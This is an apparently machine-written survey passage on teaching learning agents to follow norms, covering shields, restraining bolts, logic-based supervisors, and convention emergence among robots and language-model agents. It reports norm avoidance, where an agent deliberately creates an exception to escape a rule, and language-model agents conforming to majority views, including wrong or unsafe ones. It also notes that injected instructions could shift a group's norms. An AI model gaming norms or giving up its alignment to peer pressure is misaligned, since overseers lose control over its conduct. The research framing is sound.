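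If the model is right, the robot never enters the bay, even in its first hour of training, no matter how long the detour is or how valuable the parcel. But if pallets close the detour completely, the robot waits at the edge of the bay and loses a point per step until somebody moves them. A shield that blocks only forbidden moves cannot detect that a delivery has become impossible.

### Why deadlines need memory

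The ban on the bay depends only on where the robot is, but the aisle duty also depends on how long priority robot P has been waiting. A penalty based on positions alone is the same whether robot R still has time to leave or is already late, so R either loses points even while leaving as fast as it can or loses none for being late.

The solution is to extend the state with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur. For the aisle it needs 21 states, numbered 0 to 20. It stays at 0 while no priority robot is waiting, counts the steps once P has arrived, and returns to 0 when R leaves. If R is still inside one step after the count reaches 20, the automaton registers a violation and R loses points. R's policy takes its position and the count as input, so R can learn to hurry as the count rises.

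A shield needs the same count. If R is 6 squares from the exit, the shield has to send R out when the count reaches 14, because one step later R could no longer reach the exit in time.

With 100 possible positions for R and one such duty, there are 2,100 combinations to learn about. Each further duty adds its own automaton and multiplies the number of combinations, so ten duties with 20-step deadlines would give about 1.7 × 10¹⁵.

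### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) attaches rewards to rules of this kind. The name comes from the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. An authority writes each rule in temporal logic and sets a reward for satisfying it. A program turns the rule into an automaton, which detects when the agent has satisfied the rule and earned the reward. The rules can refer to things that the agent does not otherwise track. For example, a delivery robot might observe only its position and battery, while the operator's rules refer to who is waiting and for how long.

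In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found that rewarding compliance with a conditional rule can discourage an agent from finishing its task. For example, a delivery robot satisfies the rule "if a priority robot is waiting, leave within 20 steps" whenever no priority robot is waiting. If it earns points for this at each step, it has a reason never to finish its delivery.

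In one example game, a merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. It gets 50 points for each item it collects and 100 for each it sells, but a rule forbids taking wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant takes the wood anyway unless the reward per compliant step exceeds about 103 points. No reward that high works, because above about 60 points the merchant stays in a bandit area, making hopeless attempts to escape while it collects points for not taking wood.

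Neufeld and colleagues therefore subtract points for violations instead, so a rule has no effect until it applies. They add exceptions as rewards that cancel a penalty. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had no wood yet, and it learned to take wood exactly once. In another, it lost 50 points if it failed to reach the market by sunset, and it learned to take a shorter and less profitable route. The automaton resets after each violation so that an agent that has broken a rule once can be penalized for breaking it again.

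With the automata, the best policy for the enlarged state is guaranteed to also be the best policy for the original problem with its history-dependent penalties. That policy may still violate the norms, depending on the size of the penalties, which the researchers set by trial and error.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat each norm as a separate objective and compute the smallest penalties that enforce a given order of priority. They prove that, if the norms never conflict, the resulting policy minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. Because discounting makes later violations count for less, a robot could still put off a single violation even if that meant committing several later.

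Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) report in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that the calculation took up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment. They moved the method to neural networks and searched for good penalties by trying 100 combinations for each set of norms, training five policies per combination. One of the longer training runs took about five hours on a single processor core, so setting the penalties for one of the harder sets of norms took around 2,500 hours of computing.

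The test was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the player can also eat the ghosts for 200 extra points each. Without norms, agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, ate an average of 3.64 ghosts per game. Under a ban on eating ghosts, they ate an average of 0.005, and their average score fell from 1,498 to 839.

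Neufeld and colleagues then added a duty to eat a ghost before the score reached 100, which conflicted with the ban and took priority over it. The PPO agents missed the deadline in 3.6% of games, compared with 73% without norms, and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, barely more than the one the duty required. With a different learning algorithm, agents missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. When agents had to learn from the screen image instead of a prepared list of features, training on the conflicting norms failed. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the choice that caused it, and the agents could not learn the connection.

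### Supervisors that consult a logic program

All these methods need someone to turn each norm into a formula or a test for violations, which is hard when norms have exceptions and define one another's terms. In 2021, Neufeld and others introduced the normative supervisor, which gives this task to a program that reasons about norms.

At every step, the supervisor translates what the agent observes into a list of facts and adds the norms as rules in a defeasible deontic logic, where stronger rules can override weaker ones. A theorem prover called SPINdle then works out which actions the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor leaves only the actions that violate the norms least. The supervisor doesn't need a model of the environment, only a way to label what the agent observes, but it can't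 foresee violations several steps ahead. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) replaced SPINdle with a different kind of reasoner, which shows that the design doesn't depend on one logic.

The supervisor can also be used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, it reports violations to the training program, and the agent receives a penalty for each. The agent keeps two estimates for every action, one of future penalties and one of future reward. It first picks out the actions with the fewest expected penalties, then chooses among those by reward. With this ordering, a penalty of 1 point works as well as one of 1,000. A warehouse robot trained this way would go around the bay even if the detour took 2,000 steps.

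The experiment used a Pac-Man maze of 5 × 3 squares with one ghost. The norms banned eating the ghost only indirectly. They required Pac-Man to be benevolent, classed eating a person as not benevolent, and counted eating the ghost as eating a person. Agents trained for 9,000 games, then played 1,000 test games.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
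| Supervisor blocks actions in play only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Supervisor gives penalties in training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Blocking alone ruined the agent's play, because it had learned to chase ghosts and the supervisor stopped it at the last moment. The paper compares this to a car that detects that a road is private only on reaching it and has to turn back. Penalties alone taught the agent to plan ahead, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Most of those violations were avoidable, since the same agent committed almost none with the supervisor switched on. The proof of strict priority assumes a perfectly trained agent, and 9,000 games were not enough to train one perfectly even in this tiny maze.

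Training and blocking therefore work better together than either does alone. In the warehouse, a robot could learn from penalties to plan its route around the bay, while a shield blocks its occasional mistakes.

### Duties that follow a breach

If R fails to clear the aisle in time, it must warn the other robots. Simple penalties work badly here. Suppose R gains 15 points by finishing its job instead of leaving, loses 1 point by sending a warning, and loses 10 points in total if it breaks one or more rules. R then gets 0 points for leaving, 4 for staying and warning, and 5 for staying silently, so it stays and sends no warning.

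The supervisor that gives penalties has the same flaw. If R must leave and can do only one thing at a time, the theorem prover derives that every other action is forbidden, including the warning. R then gets the same penalty for warning as for silence, as the paper on the Pac-Man supervisor acknowledges.

Restraining bolts avoid this because each norm has its own automaton and its own penalty. If R loses another 3 points for failing to warn, staying silently earns it 2 points and staying with a warning still earns 4, so R warns. Raising the penalty for lateness to 20 makes R leave. Neufeld and colleagues tested this with the merchant, which lost 5 points for entering a bandit area and 120 for not handing over its goods when attacked. The merchant handed over its goods in an area it had to cross and avoided a second one when it had a choice.

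An agent that has learned never to be late has little experience of being late, so its behaviour after a breach has to be tested separately. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) forces the agent into the breach, then checks whether it has the duty that follows and whether it meets that duty.

### Exceptions that agents exploit

People can disagree about whether a norm applies. The operator may want the aisle cleared at once, while the owner of a robot carrying glass wants it to move slowly. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) proposes a system called π-NoCCHIO for such cases. The learning agent is cast as Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and a set of advisers as Jiminy Cricket, his conscience.

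Each adviser represents a stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police. It presents arguments that a norm does not apply in the current situation, or that it applies after all. A "judge" program determines which arguments defeat which, decides whether the agent has broken a norm, and passes the verdict to the agent as a training signal. Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts arguments from data, so that people don't have to write them all by hand. He tests the system on several versions of a simulated taxi.

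The more interesting contribution may be a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns when a norm doesn't apply and brings that situation about on purpose. For example, the aisle rule excuses a robot whose exits are blocked. A robot rewarded for finishing its job could learn to wait until another robot parks at the far end, and then use the exception. Neither a penalty nor a shield would stop this, because the robot breaks no rule.

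Banning every action that leads to an exception would be too strict, because robots can also end up in one without trying to evade the norm. Alcaraz's test scenarios therefore vary whether the agent or something else makes the norm inapplicable, and whether the agent can reach its goal while fully complying. Some also include a second goal that takes the agent through the exception anyway.

### Whether an optimiser can follow a norm

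The robot with the 7-point penalty breaks the ban on the bay whenever it gains more than 7 points by doing so. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that every system driven purely by optimisation weighs penalties against gains in this way, and that such systems cannot respond to norms at all. She applies the argument mainly to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer.

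According to Sarma, a system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain can compensate for crossing them. It must also be able to stop when such a boundary is under threat, even if continuing has the highest expected value. An optimiser does neither, since it combines all considerations into a single score and always pursues a higher one. She adds that an infinite penalty would not help, because it is mathematically unstable and still part of a maximisation. For example, if every route through the warehouse carries some tiny risk of skidding into the bay, every route has an expected value of minus infinity, and the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

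Sarma's argument is convincing about fixed penalties, but less so about the other methods. A shield sorts actions into permitted and forbidden without comparing their value, and it interrupts the robot when it detects a boundary, which looks very much like what her two conditions require. She limits her claim to systems whose every step comes from maximising an objective, so it does not cover a robot with a shield or a logic-based supervisor. She could reply that the shield, not the robot, follows the norm. This matters for whether the robot deserves to be called an agent, but it does not affect the safety of the people in the loading bay.

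Sarma argues that training must compress all values into one number, which is the usual method for language models. Strict priority is a harder case for her argument, because the learner itself does not trade compliance for reward. The Pac-Man agent kept separate estimates for penalties and reward, and compared penalties first.

On any given floor where full compliance is possible, some finite penalty leads to the same best policy as giving the norm strict priority. With a 20-step detour, any penalty above 16 is enough. An observer could tell a robot with such a penalty from one with strict priority only by changing the floor, for example by making the detour longer.

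Absolute boundaries can also keep an agent from doing its job. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) imagine a self-driving car that never leaves the garage, because its highest priority is to avoid collisions and every trip carries some risk. They therefore weaken the priorities so that a large improvement on a lower-priority norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher-priority one. People who drive to work make a similar trade, and few would say this makes them incapable of following traffic law. A norm can forbid deliberately driving into someone without requiring that the risk of a collision be zero.

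Sarma argues more convincingly that norms cover situations nobody has listed, whereas a shield enforces only the rules it contains. If the operator bans robots from the loading bay and workers start unloading in the corridor instead, the shield does not keep robots away from them. None of the methods for norms stated in advance solves this problem.

### Several learners on one floor

Most of this research trains one agent at a time. Makarova and Abbas treat all other agents as part of the environment's randomness, which is reasonable while those agents keep to fixed policies. If the other agents are learning too, the probabilities change. A policy that stayed out of the bay with probability 0.85 in last week's traffic may no longer do so this week.

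A penalty can become less effective as more robots comply with the norm. Suppose that each additional robot on the detour adds one step of waiting. A robot alone needs 10 steps for the detour, while crossing the bay totals 11, including a penalty of 7, so it stays out. With two others on the route, the detour takes 12 steps and crossing becomes the better choice. If the owner tuned the penalty on an empty floor, it would be too low when the floor is busy.

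Shields can cause deadlock. If two robots meet and each shield blocks movement towards the other robot, both may wait forever, like the four robots that all give way at a crossing. A single shield for the whole floor could avoid this, but the owners would have to share control of their robots, and the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of robots. Alternatively, each shield can enforce a social law, such as the queueing rule for the aisle, and be designed on the assumption that the other robots follow it too, but the guarantee then holds only while every owner keeps their shields switched on.

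A deadline can penalize a robot for something it couldn't prevent. If robot B parks at the exit, R's automaton still counts to 20 and R loses points. The designer can add an exception for blocked exits, but if R and B have the same owner and share a reward, they may learn to block exits for each other. A designer who trains R alone, treating B as a moving part of the environment, would never see this happen.

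## How conventions arise from repeated interaction

If the operator never says which side of the wide corridors to use, robots that learn from their encounters will usually settle on one side, because each robot does better when it matches the others. Game theorists call this situation a coordination game. The players can agree in more than one way, and all do worse if they don't agree.

### Why a small lead grows

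Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor and each picks a side at the same moment. If both keep to their left, or both to their right, they pass and get 4 points each. If one keeps left and the other right, they block each other and lose 1 point each. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2007) used these payoffs in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions* to model drivers choosing a side of the road.

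Let x be the share of robots that keep left. A robot's average payoff per encounter is then

$$\text{left: } 4x - (1-x) = 5x - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{right: } 4(1-x) - x = 4 - 5x$$

When half the robots keep left (x = 0.5), either side yields 1.5 points per encounter. If 55% keep left, left yields 1.75 and right yields 1.25, so robots that learn from their payoffs start to move left. At 70%, left yields 2.5 and right only 0.5. The lead grows until all the robots keep left and get 4 points per encounter. If the first few encounters had gone the other way, all the robots would have ended up on the right.

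Once all the robots keep left, this convention is hard to undo, because a robot that switches to the right gets −1 instead of 4.

### Learning from payoffs and from other robots

The simplest learning rule is to repeat whatever has worked best. Under a version called highest cumulative reward, a robot adds up what each action has earned over its last few encounters and picks the action with the higher total. Suppose a robot earned 11 points from keeping left four times, three of which matched the other robot's choice, and 9 points from keeping right six times, three of which matched. It keeps left in the next encounter. In a class of games that includes this one, the rule guarantees that the robots eventually reach a convention.

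However, comparing total points favours whatever the robot has done most often. If it had kept left only twice and matched both times, left would have earned 8 points against 9 for right, so the robot would keep right even though keeping left had matched every time.

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, uses a running estimate Q of each action's payoff instead. After each encounter, the robot moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward r that it received:

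$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

With α at 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, one match raises the estimate to 0.4, and a clash then lowers it to 0.26. The robot usually takes the action with the higher estimate but occasionally tries the other one. Older encounters gradually count for less, so the robot can adapt if the convention changes.

Earlier models of norm emergence mostly assumed that agents could observe many of the interactions between others. *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) proposed a model in which agents cannot observe others' interactions and learn only from their own. Each agent meets one randomly chosen partner at a time and cannot tell its partners apart. It was not obvious that this would produce a convention, since the partner keeps changing and is learning too, but in simulations the whole population converged.

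A robot can also imitate others. Teaching material from the Cultural Evolution Society distinguishes copying more successful agents from copying the most common norm. A robot that copies success has to know how well others are doing, which competing owners may not reveal. Copying the majority only requires seeing which side others take, but the robot then adopts the convention without checking whether it is any good.

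### Neighbourhoods and lasting splits

Mukherjee and colleagues placed 225 learning agents on a 15 × 15 grid and let each interact only with agents within a set distance. They considered a norm to have emerged once the average payoff reached 3.5, which means agents matched in 90% of encounters. If partners met at random, about 95% of agents would have to choose the same action to match that often. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* describes James Kittock's looser criterion, which requires only 90% of agents to choose the same action.

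Mukherjee and colleagues found that agents with only four neighbours developed a norm fastest, while populations in which any agent could meet any other were slowest. Agents with few neighbours kept meeting the same ones, so each had more influence on the others. The researchers had thought small neighbourhoods might delay agreement by first producing conflicting local norms.

This seems to conflict with a review by Cordova, Taverner and colleagues (2024), *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems*, which lists larger neighbourhoods among the factors that help norms spread. The likely explanation is that Mukherjee and colleagues' agents each picked one neighbour per step, so agents with more neighbours met each one less often. Agents that observe all their neighbours at once don't have this limitation.

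Sen and Airiau found that two groups can still develop different norms if they rarely interact. Suppose the warehouse has two halls of equal size, and robots keep left in hall A and right in hall B. If a share ε of each robot's encounters are with robots from the other hall, a robot from hall A averages 4 − 5ε per encounter by keeping left and 5ε − 1 by keeping right. Left is better for it as long as ε is below one half. With 20% of encounters across halls, a robot averages 3 by keeping to its own hall's side and 0 by switching, so no robot switches, although all of them would get 4 under a common convention.

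Cordova and colleagues note that weak ties, the occasional links between groups, help norms spread between them. In the two halls, such links would help most before each hall has settled on a convention. After that, a few visitors from the other hall just collide more often.

### The naming game with language models

Agents that run on language models can also form conventions without further training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five encounters but did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger population.

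The main experiments used groups of 24 agents. Each group ran on one of four models, all now old: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every group agreed on one name, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed.

All the letters were equally good, but some became the convention far more often than others. In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third encounter, they chose M 56.3% of the time, and their groups went on to favour it.

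The bias came from how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M with 85% probability, but one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q with only 45% probability. The agents were therefore unbiased only before they had any history, which is a more precise description than Ashery and colleagues' "collective bias" that can arise without individual bias. A tester could find the bias in a single agent by giving it made-up histories, but not by asking it for a letter once.

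#### Why larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history of up to five encounters, 1,365 histories in all. They then used these probabilities to simulate far larger groups than they could have studied by querying the models at every step.

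Interaction sometimes amplified an individual preference, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in agreement on "African" rose with the size of the group:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
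|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Flint and colleagues explain this with an equation for very large populations:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term removes the agents that leave state k, and the sum adds those that arrive. The equation is deterministic, so a population that starts without memories always reaches the same outcome. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can lead to the other word.

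A small trial can therefore mislead a robot owner. If the corridors worked like this pair of words, ten robots would settle on the less favoured side in 28% of trials, but a fleet of 1,000 would never do so. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Some large Llama groups never agreed on two of the word pairs. Flint and colleagues did not test groups that mixed models, or groups in which agents met only some of the others. Both are likely in a shared warehouse.

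### How many agents can overturn a convention

Once a convention has formed, a committed minority, a group of agents that always does something else, can overturn it. Suppose all the robots keep right until one owner brings in robots that always keep left. Each ordinary robot copies what most of its last three partners did. If a share p of all robots keeps left, an ordinary robot has met mostly left-keepers with probability 3p² − 2p³. With a committed share c, the next value of p is

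$$p' = c + (1-c)(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

If 10% of the robots are committed to keeping left, the total share that keeps left rises to about 17% and stops there. If more than one ninth (about 11%) are committed, the total rises until every robot keeps left. Longer memories make the old convention more stable. The committed share has to exceed about 17% if robots remember five encounters, and about 22% if they remember nine. If they remember only one, any committed minority eventually leads all the robots to keep left.

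Shymanski and colleagues found the same effect of memory in simulations where agents copied the majority of their neighbours, but movement mattered more. A committed minority that stayed in place had to make up roughly 25% of the population for everyone to adopt its convention. Even slight movement cut this share by about a factor of ten, because the committed agents kept reaching new neighbours. Doubling their number cut the time to full adoption to roughly a third. Population size made almost no difference.

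In most of these set-ups, the new convention always replaced the old one if the simulation ran long enough. This partly reflects the model's design, since committed agents never abandon the new convention and ordinary agents have no reason to prefer the old one.

Ashery and colleagues let a group of language-model agents settle on one of two names, then added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, compared with about 25% in an earlier experiment with people. It was much smaller when the group had settled on the name that the model's agents tended to abandon than when it had settled on the one they favoured. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name even without committed agents. The 2% figure comes from a test with a different group size, memory and time limit, so it is not strictly comparable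 with the others.

An operator could use a committed minority to replace a poor convention, but an attacker could use one too. Ashery and colleagues warn that someone could influence a group's norms by injecting instructions into some of its agents.

### Following the majority in groups of up to 1,000

Agents may also agree when they gain nothing from it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless options. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it which option each of the others supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward, and no instruction to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building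 consensus* (2026).

If m is the lead of the first option, meaning its share minus the other's, nearly all the models chose it with a probability close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Suppose 60% of the agents support the first option, so that m is 0.2. With β at 0, an agent ignores the others and picks that option half the time. With β at 1, the agent picks it about 60% of the time, which roughly reproduces the current split. With β at 3, the agent picks it 77% of the time, so the lead grows quickly.

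Physicists use the same formula for magnets in which each atom tends to align with the rest. De Marzo and colleagues derive from this model that a group of N agents reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above about ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that level, a few agents keep switching away, and the time to full agreement grows exponentially with group size.

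For most models, β also fell as the list of other agents grew, so each had a largest group that could agree in practice. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required β at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The evidence is most limited at this size, because the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree was measured in only one run.

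These limits are consistent with the finding that large groups agree easily in the naming game. An agent in that game sees only its last five encounters, however large the group is, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' agents had to read a list of up to 999 others. Robots that meet in corridors are closer to the naming game, while those that consult a public board of everyone's choices are closer to the majority experiment.

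Agreement on a meaningless option is also very different from teamwork. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results do not show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks".

Following the majority can do harm when one option is worse. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that two follow-up preprints suggest agents may conform to wrong answers and unsafe values. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) raise the concern in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that developers align models one at a time, while social influence in a group may override that alignment.

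### Poor conventions, unfair conventions and conflicting interests

A group can get stuck with a convention that is worse for everyone than an alternative. Suppose the charging points are on the left, so that two robots that both keep left get 6 points each instead of 4. If a share x of the robots keep left, keeping left earns 7x − 1 points on average and keeping right still earns 4 − 5x, so left is better only when more than 5/12 of the robots, about 42%, use it. If all of them keep right, the first robot to switch gets −1. An exercise from the Cultural Evolution Society describes the same problem, in which a better norm does poorly while it is rare.

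The operator can get the robots out of this trap by announcing that everyone keeps left from Monday, as with a designed traffic law. If the owners expect each other to comply, they have no reason to hold out. Designers can also let conventions form in simulation first and discard the poor ones. Pal, Philion and colleagues found in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* that road rules can emerge in simulated driving as the best way to maximise traffic flow. Competing owners, however, would each train their robots to improve their own deliveries rather than traffic flow across the whole floor.

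Conventions can also be unfair. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022) contrasts choosing which side of the road to drive on with a harder case, in which two drivers reach a junction together and one has to yield. Suppose the robot that goes first gets 4 points, the one that yields gets 1, both get −1 if neither yields, and both get 0 if both do. If the convention is that eastbound robots go first, an owner whose robots mostly travel west gets the lower score almost every time. Its robots still yield, because they would score −1 instead of 1 if they refused. Taking turns would give each robot an average of 2.5.

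*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) proposes to build concern for others into the agents' decisions, so that the norms that emerge are fairer and improve the group's welfare. A robot that only added the other robot's points to its own would rate the outcome at the junction the same whichever robot yielded, since the total is 5 either way. To favor a fairer norm, it would have to consider how the points are divided. Owners would also have to accept robots that sometimes give up points to a competitor.

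Self-interest keeps a convention in place only where the agents' interests largely coincide. They coincide less when robots compete for something scarce. Johnson (2026) studies such competition in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, with charging slots among the examples. If ten robots share two charging stations with five places each, copying the majority is the wrong rule because it sends too many robots to the same station. A convention can still work if it treats robots differently, for instance by sending odd-numbered robots to one station and even-numbered ones to the other.

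Each station has only four places, so two robots have to wait. If they can take another robot's reserved place, no convention makes waiting the better choice for them. Reservations will therefore hold only if somebody blocks or sanctions robots that ignore them.

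## Learning norms from sanctions

Some norms require an agent to do work that mostly benefits others. Suppose torn packaging collects in the corridors of a warehouse with ten robots. A robot that clears a piece loses 3 points for the steps it takes, and each of the ten robots, including that one, gains 1 point. If every robot clears one piece, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7 points. If one robot leaves its piece and the other nine still clear theirs, that robot gets 9. If no robot clears its piece, they all get 0.

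Economists call this free-riding. A robot is 2 points better off free-riding whatever the others do, so robots that learn only from these payoffs will stop clearing packaging. Keeping to the right sustains itself once most robots do it, but clearing packaging lasts only if free-riding is penalized.

### Who pays for punishment

The operator in the earlier examples watched the floor and collected fines. Without an operator, the robots have to punish each other. Suppose a robot can block a free-rider's path, in which case the free-rider loses 4 points and the punisher loses 2. Free-riding saves 2 points, so it stops being worthwhile once other robots punish it more than half the time.

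However, the punisher gets back only 1 point for each piece that the free-rider clears as a result. It breaks even after two pieces, but would still have done better if another robot had punished the free-rider. If every robot waits for another to act, nobody punishes and the corridors fill up. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which the punisher gives up points to punish but everyone benefits. The robots could also punish those that fail to punish, but then some robot has to give up points for that punishment too.

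People also have norms about punishing. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) calls these metanorms, notes that they vary substantially between societies, and examines whether people can learn them by watching how others respond to violations. Designers can instill a metanorm in artificial agents more directly, by giving each agent a motive to punish whatever its group punishes.

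### The Classifier Norm Model

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built an agent of this kind and called the design the Classifier Norm Model. The agent starts without any norms and learns them from a public record of punishments, as follows:

1. Whenever agent i is close enough to punish agent j, the record gains an entry. It contains c, which is what i saw just before it chose, and z, which is 1 if i punished j and 0 if it did not. Not punishing counts as approval. Every agent receives all the entries.
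2. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier Ψ, a small neural network that takes a view c and outputs the probability that the group would punish in that situation.
3. When an agent punishes another, it gets a bonus if its classifier predicted punishment and a penalty if it did not.
4. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its reward from the game plus these bonuses and penalties.

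The classifier learns by minimising the cross-entropy between its predictions and the M entries in the record:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)} \left[-z\log \Psi(c) - (1-z)\log(1-\Psi(c))\right]$$

If an agent was punished, the entry adds about 0.11 to the sum when the classifier had given punishment a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it had given 0.1. Training reduces the sum, which moves the classifier's predictions towards the group's actual behaviour.

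The bonus in step 3 depends on the agent's view o and its action a:

$$\Omega(o,a) = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } a \text{ punishes and } \Psi(o) \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if } a \text{ punishes and } \Psi(o) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ does not punish} \end{cases}$$

Agents learn to comply because punishment makes them lose time and points. They get no bonus for complying. In the experiments, agents punished others with a short-range beam. The first hit froze the target for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps took 10 points from the target and removed it from the game for another 25 steps.

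#### How a weak pattern becomes a norm

Counting inaction as approval could easily have ruined the method. If most robots leave punishment to others, most encounters with free-riders will be recorded as approval. Suppose robots punish 10 out of 100 free-riders they meet and mistakenly punish 2 out of 100 robots that clear packaging. A classifier trained directly on these entries would estimate the chance of punishment for free-riding at 0.1, well below 0.5, and robots would then lose points for punishing free-riders.

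In practice, Vinitsky and colleagues gave the punished and unpunished entries equal total weight in training. Free-riders make up 83% of the punished robots here but only 48% of the unpunished ones, so the classifier's output for a free-rider is 0.83/(0.83 + 0.48), or about 0.63. Robots get a bonus for punishing free-riders, so they punish them more often, which makes the pattern clearer in the next entries in the record. The researchers call this a bandwagon effect.

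The bonus also solves the second-order problem among the robots. A robot that loses 2 points by punishing and gets 1 back needs a bonus of more than 1 to make punishing worthwhile. But the owners still face the problem, because they have to choose to install the bonus. All the agents in the experiments with the model had it, whereas in a shared warehouse an owner could leave it out, avoid losing points by punishing, and still benefit from the clear corridors.

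Owners might agree to a public record of sanctions, because it does not reveal their robots' rewards or policies. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine competing companies' self-driving cars logging every honk in a shared database, so that a car can learn the driving customs of a new city.

### Berries and pollution

The first of two test games, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents and 384 sites where red, green or blue berries grow. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other eight get 2 points for a green berry, and no agent prefers blue. An agent can replant a site in another colour but cannot eat while doing so.

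The chance that a berry grows at a site is proportional to the number of berries of that colour. A field of one colour therefore produces berries about three times as fast as an evenly mixed one. The agents have to agree on a colour, although half of them would prefer a different one, and enough of them have to spend time planting the agreed colour.

In the second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents get 1 point for each apple they eat. Two kinds of pollution slow apple growth, and cleaning helps only if most agents clean the same kind. If the agents remove both kinds equally, no apples grow.

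Free-riding is easy to see in both games, because an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned and tends to turn grey when it only eats. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents learned to keep recolouring berries so that others would not mistake them for free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the game so that agents turn grey less often once one colour dominates.

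The experiments included 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game, each from a different random starting point, and compared the model with the same learning algorithm without a classifier. In the berry game, the most common colour took up more than half the sites on average under the model, compared with a third in an even mix. The agents also earned more in total, even with punishments subtracted and bonuses left out. In the pollution game, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution and again earned more.

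Agents with the classifier punished about as often as those without it in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so less punishment does not explain the result. Agents without the classifier also used the beam to drive rivals away from food, while those with it aimed more at free-riders and at agents that planted the wrong colour.

Results varied widely between runs, and some groups settled on blue. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those that don't plant, the classifier learns to approve of blue, and the group then punishes agents that plant anything else. An all-blue field gives every agent 1 point per berry, while an all-red or all-green field gives an average of 1.5. So the method can produce a norm that every agent would prefer to replace, much as robots can get stuck keeping to the worse side of a corridor, except that here the group also punishes agents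 that deviate.

#### What the model needs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by changing them one at a time in the pollution game, with ten runs for each change.

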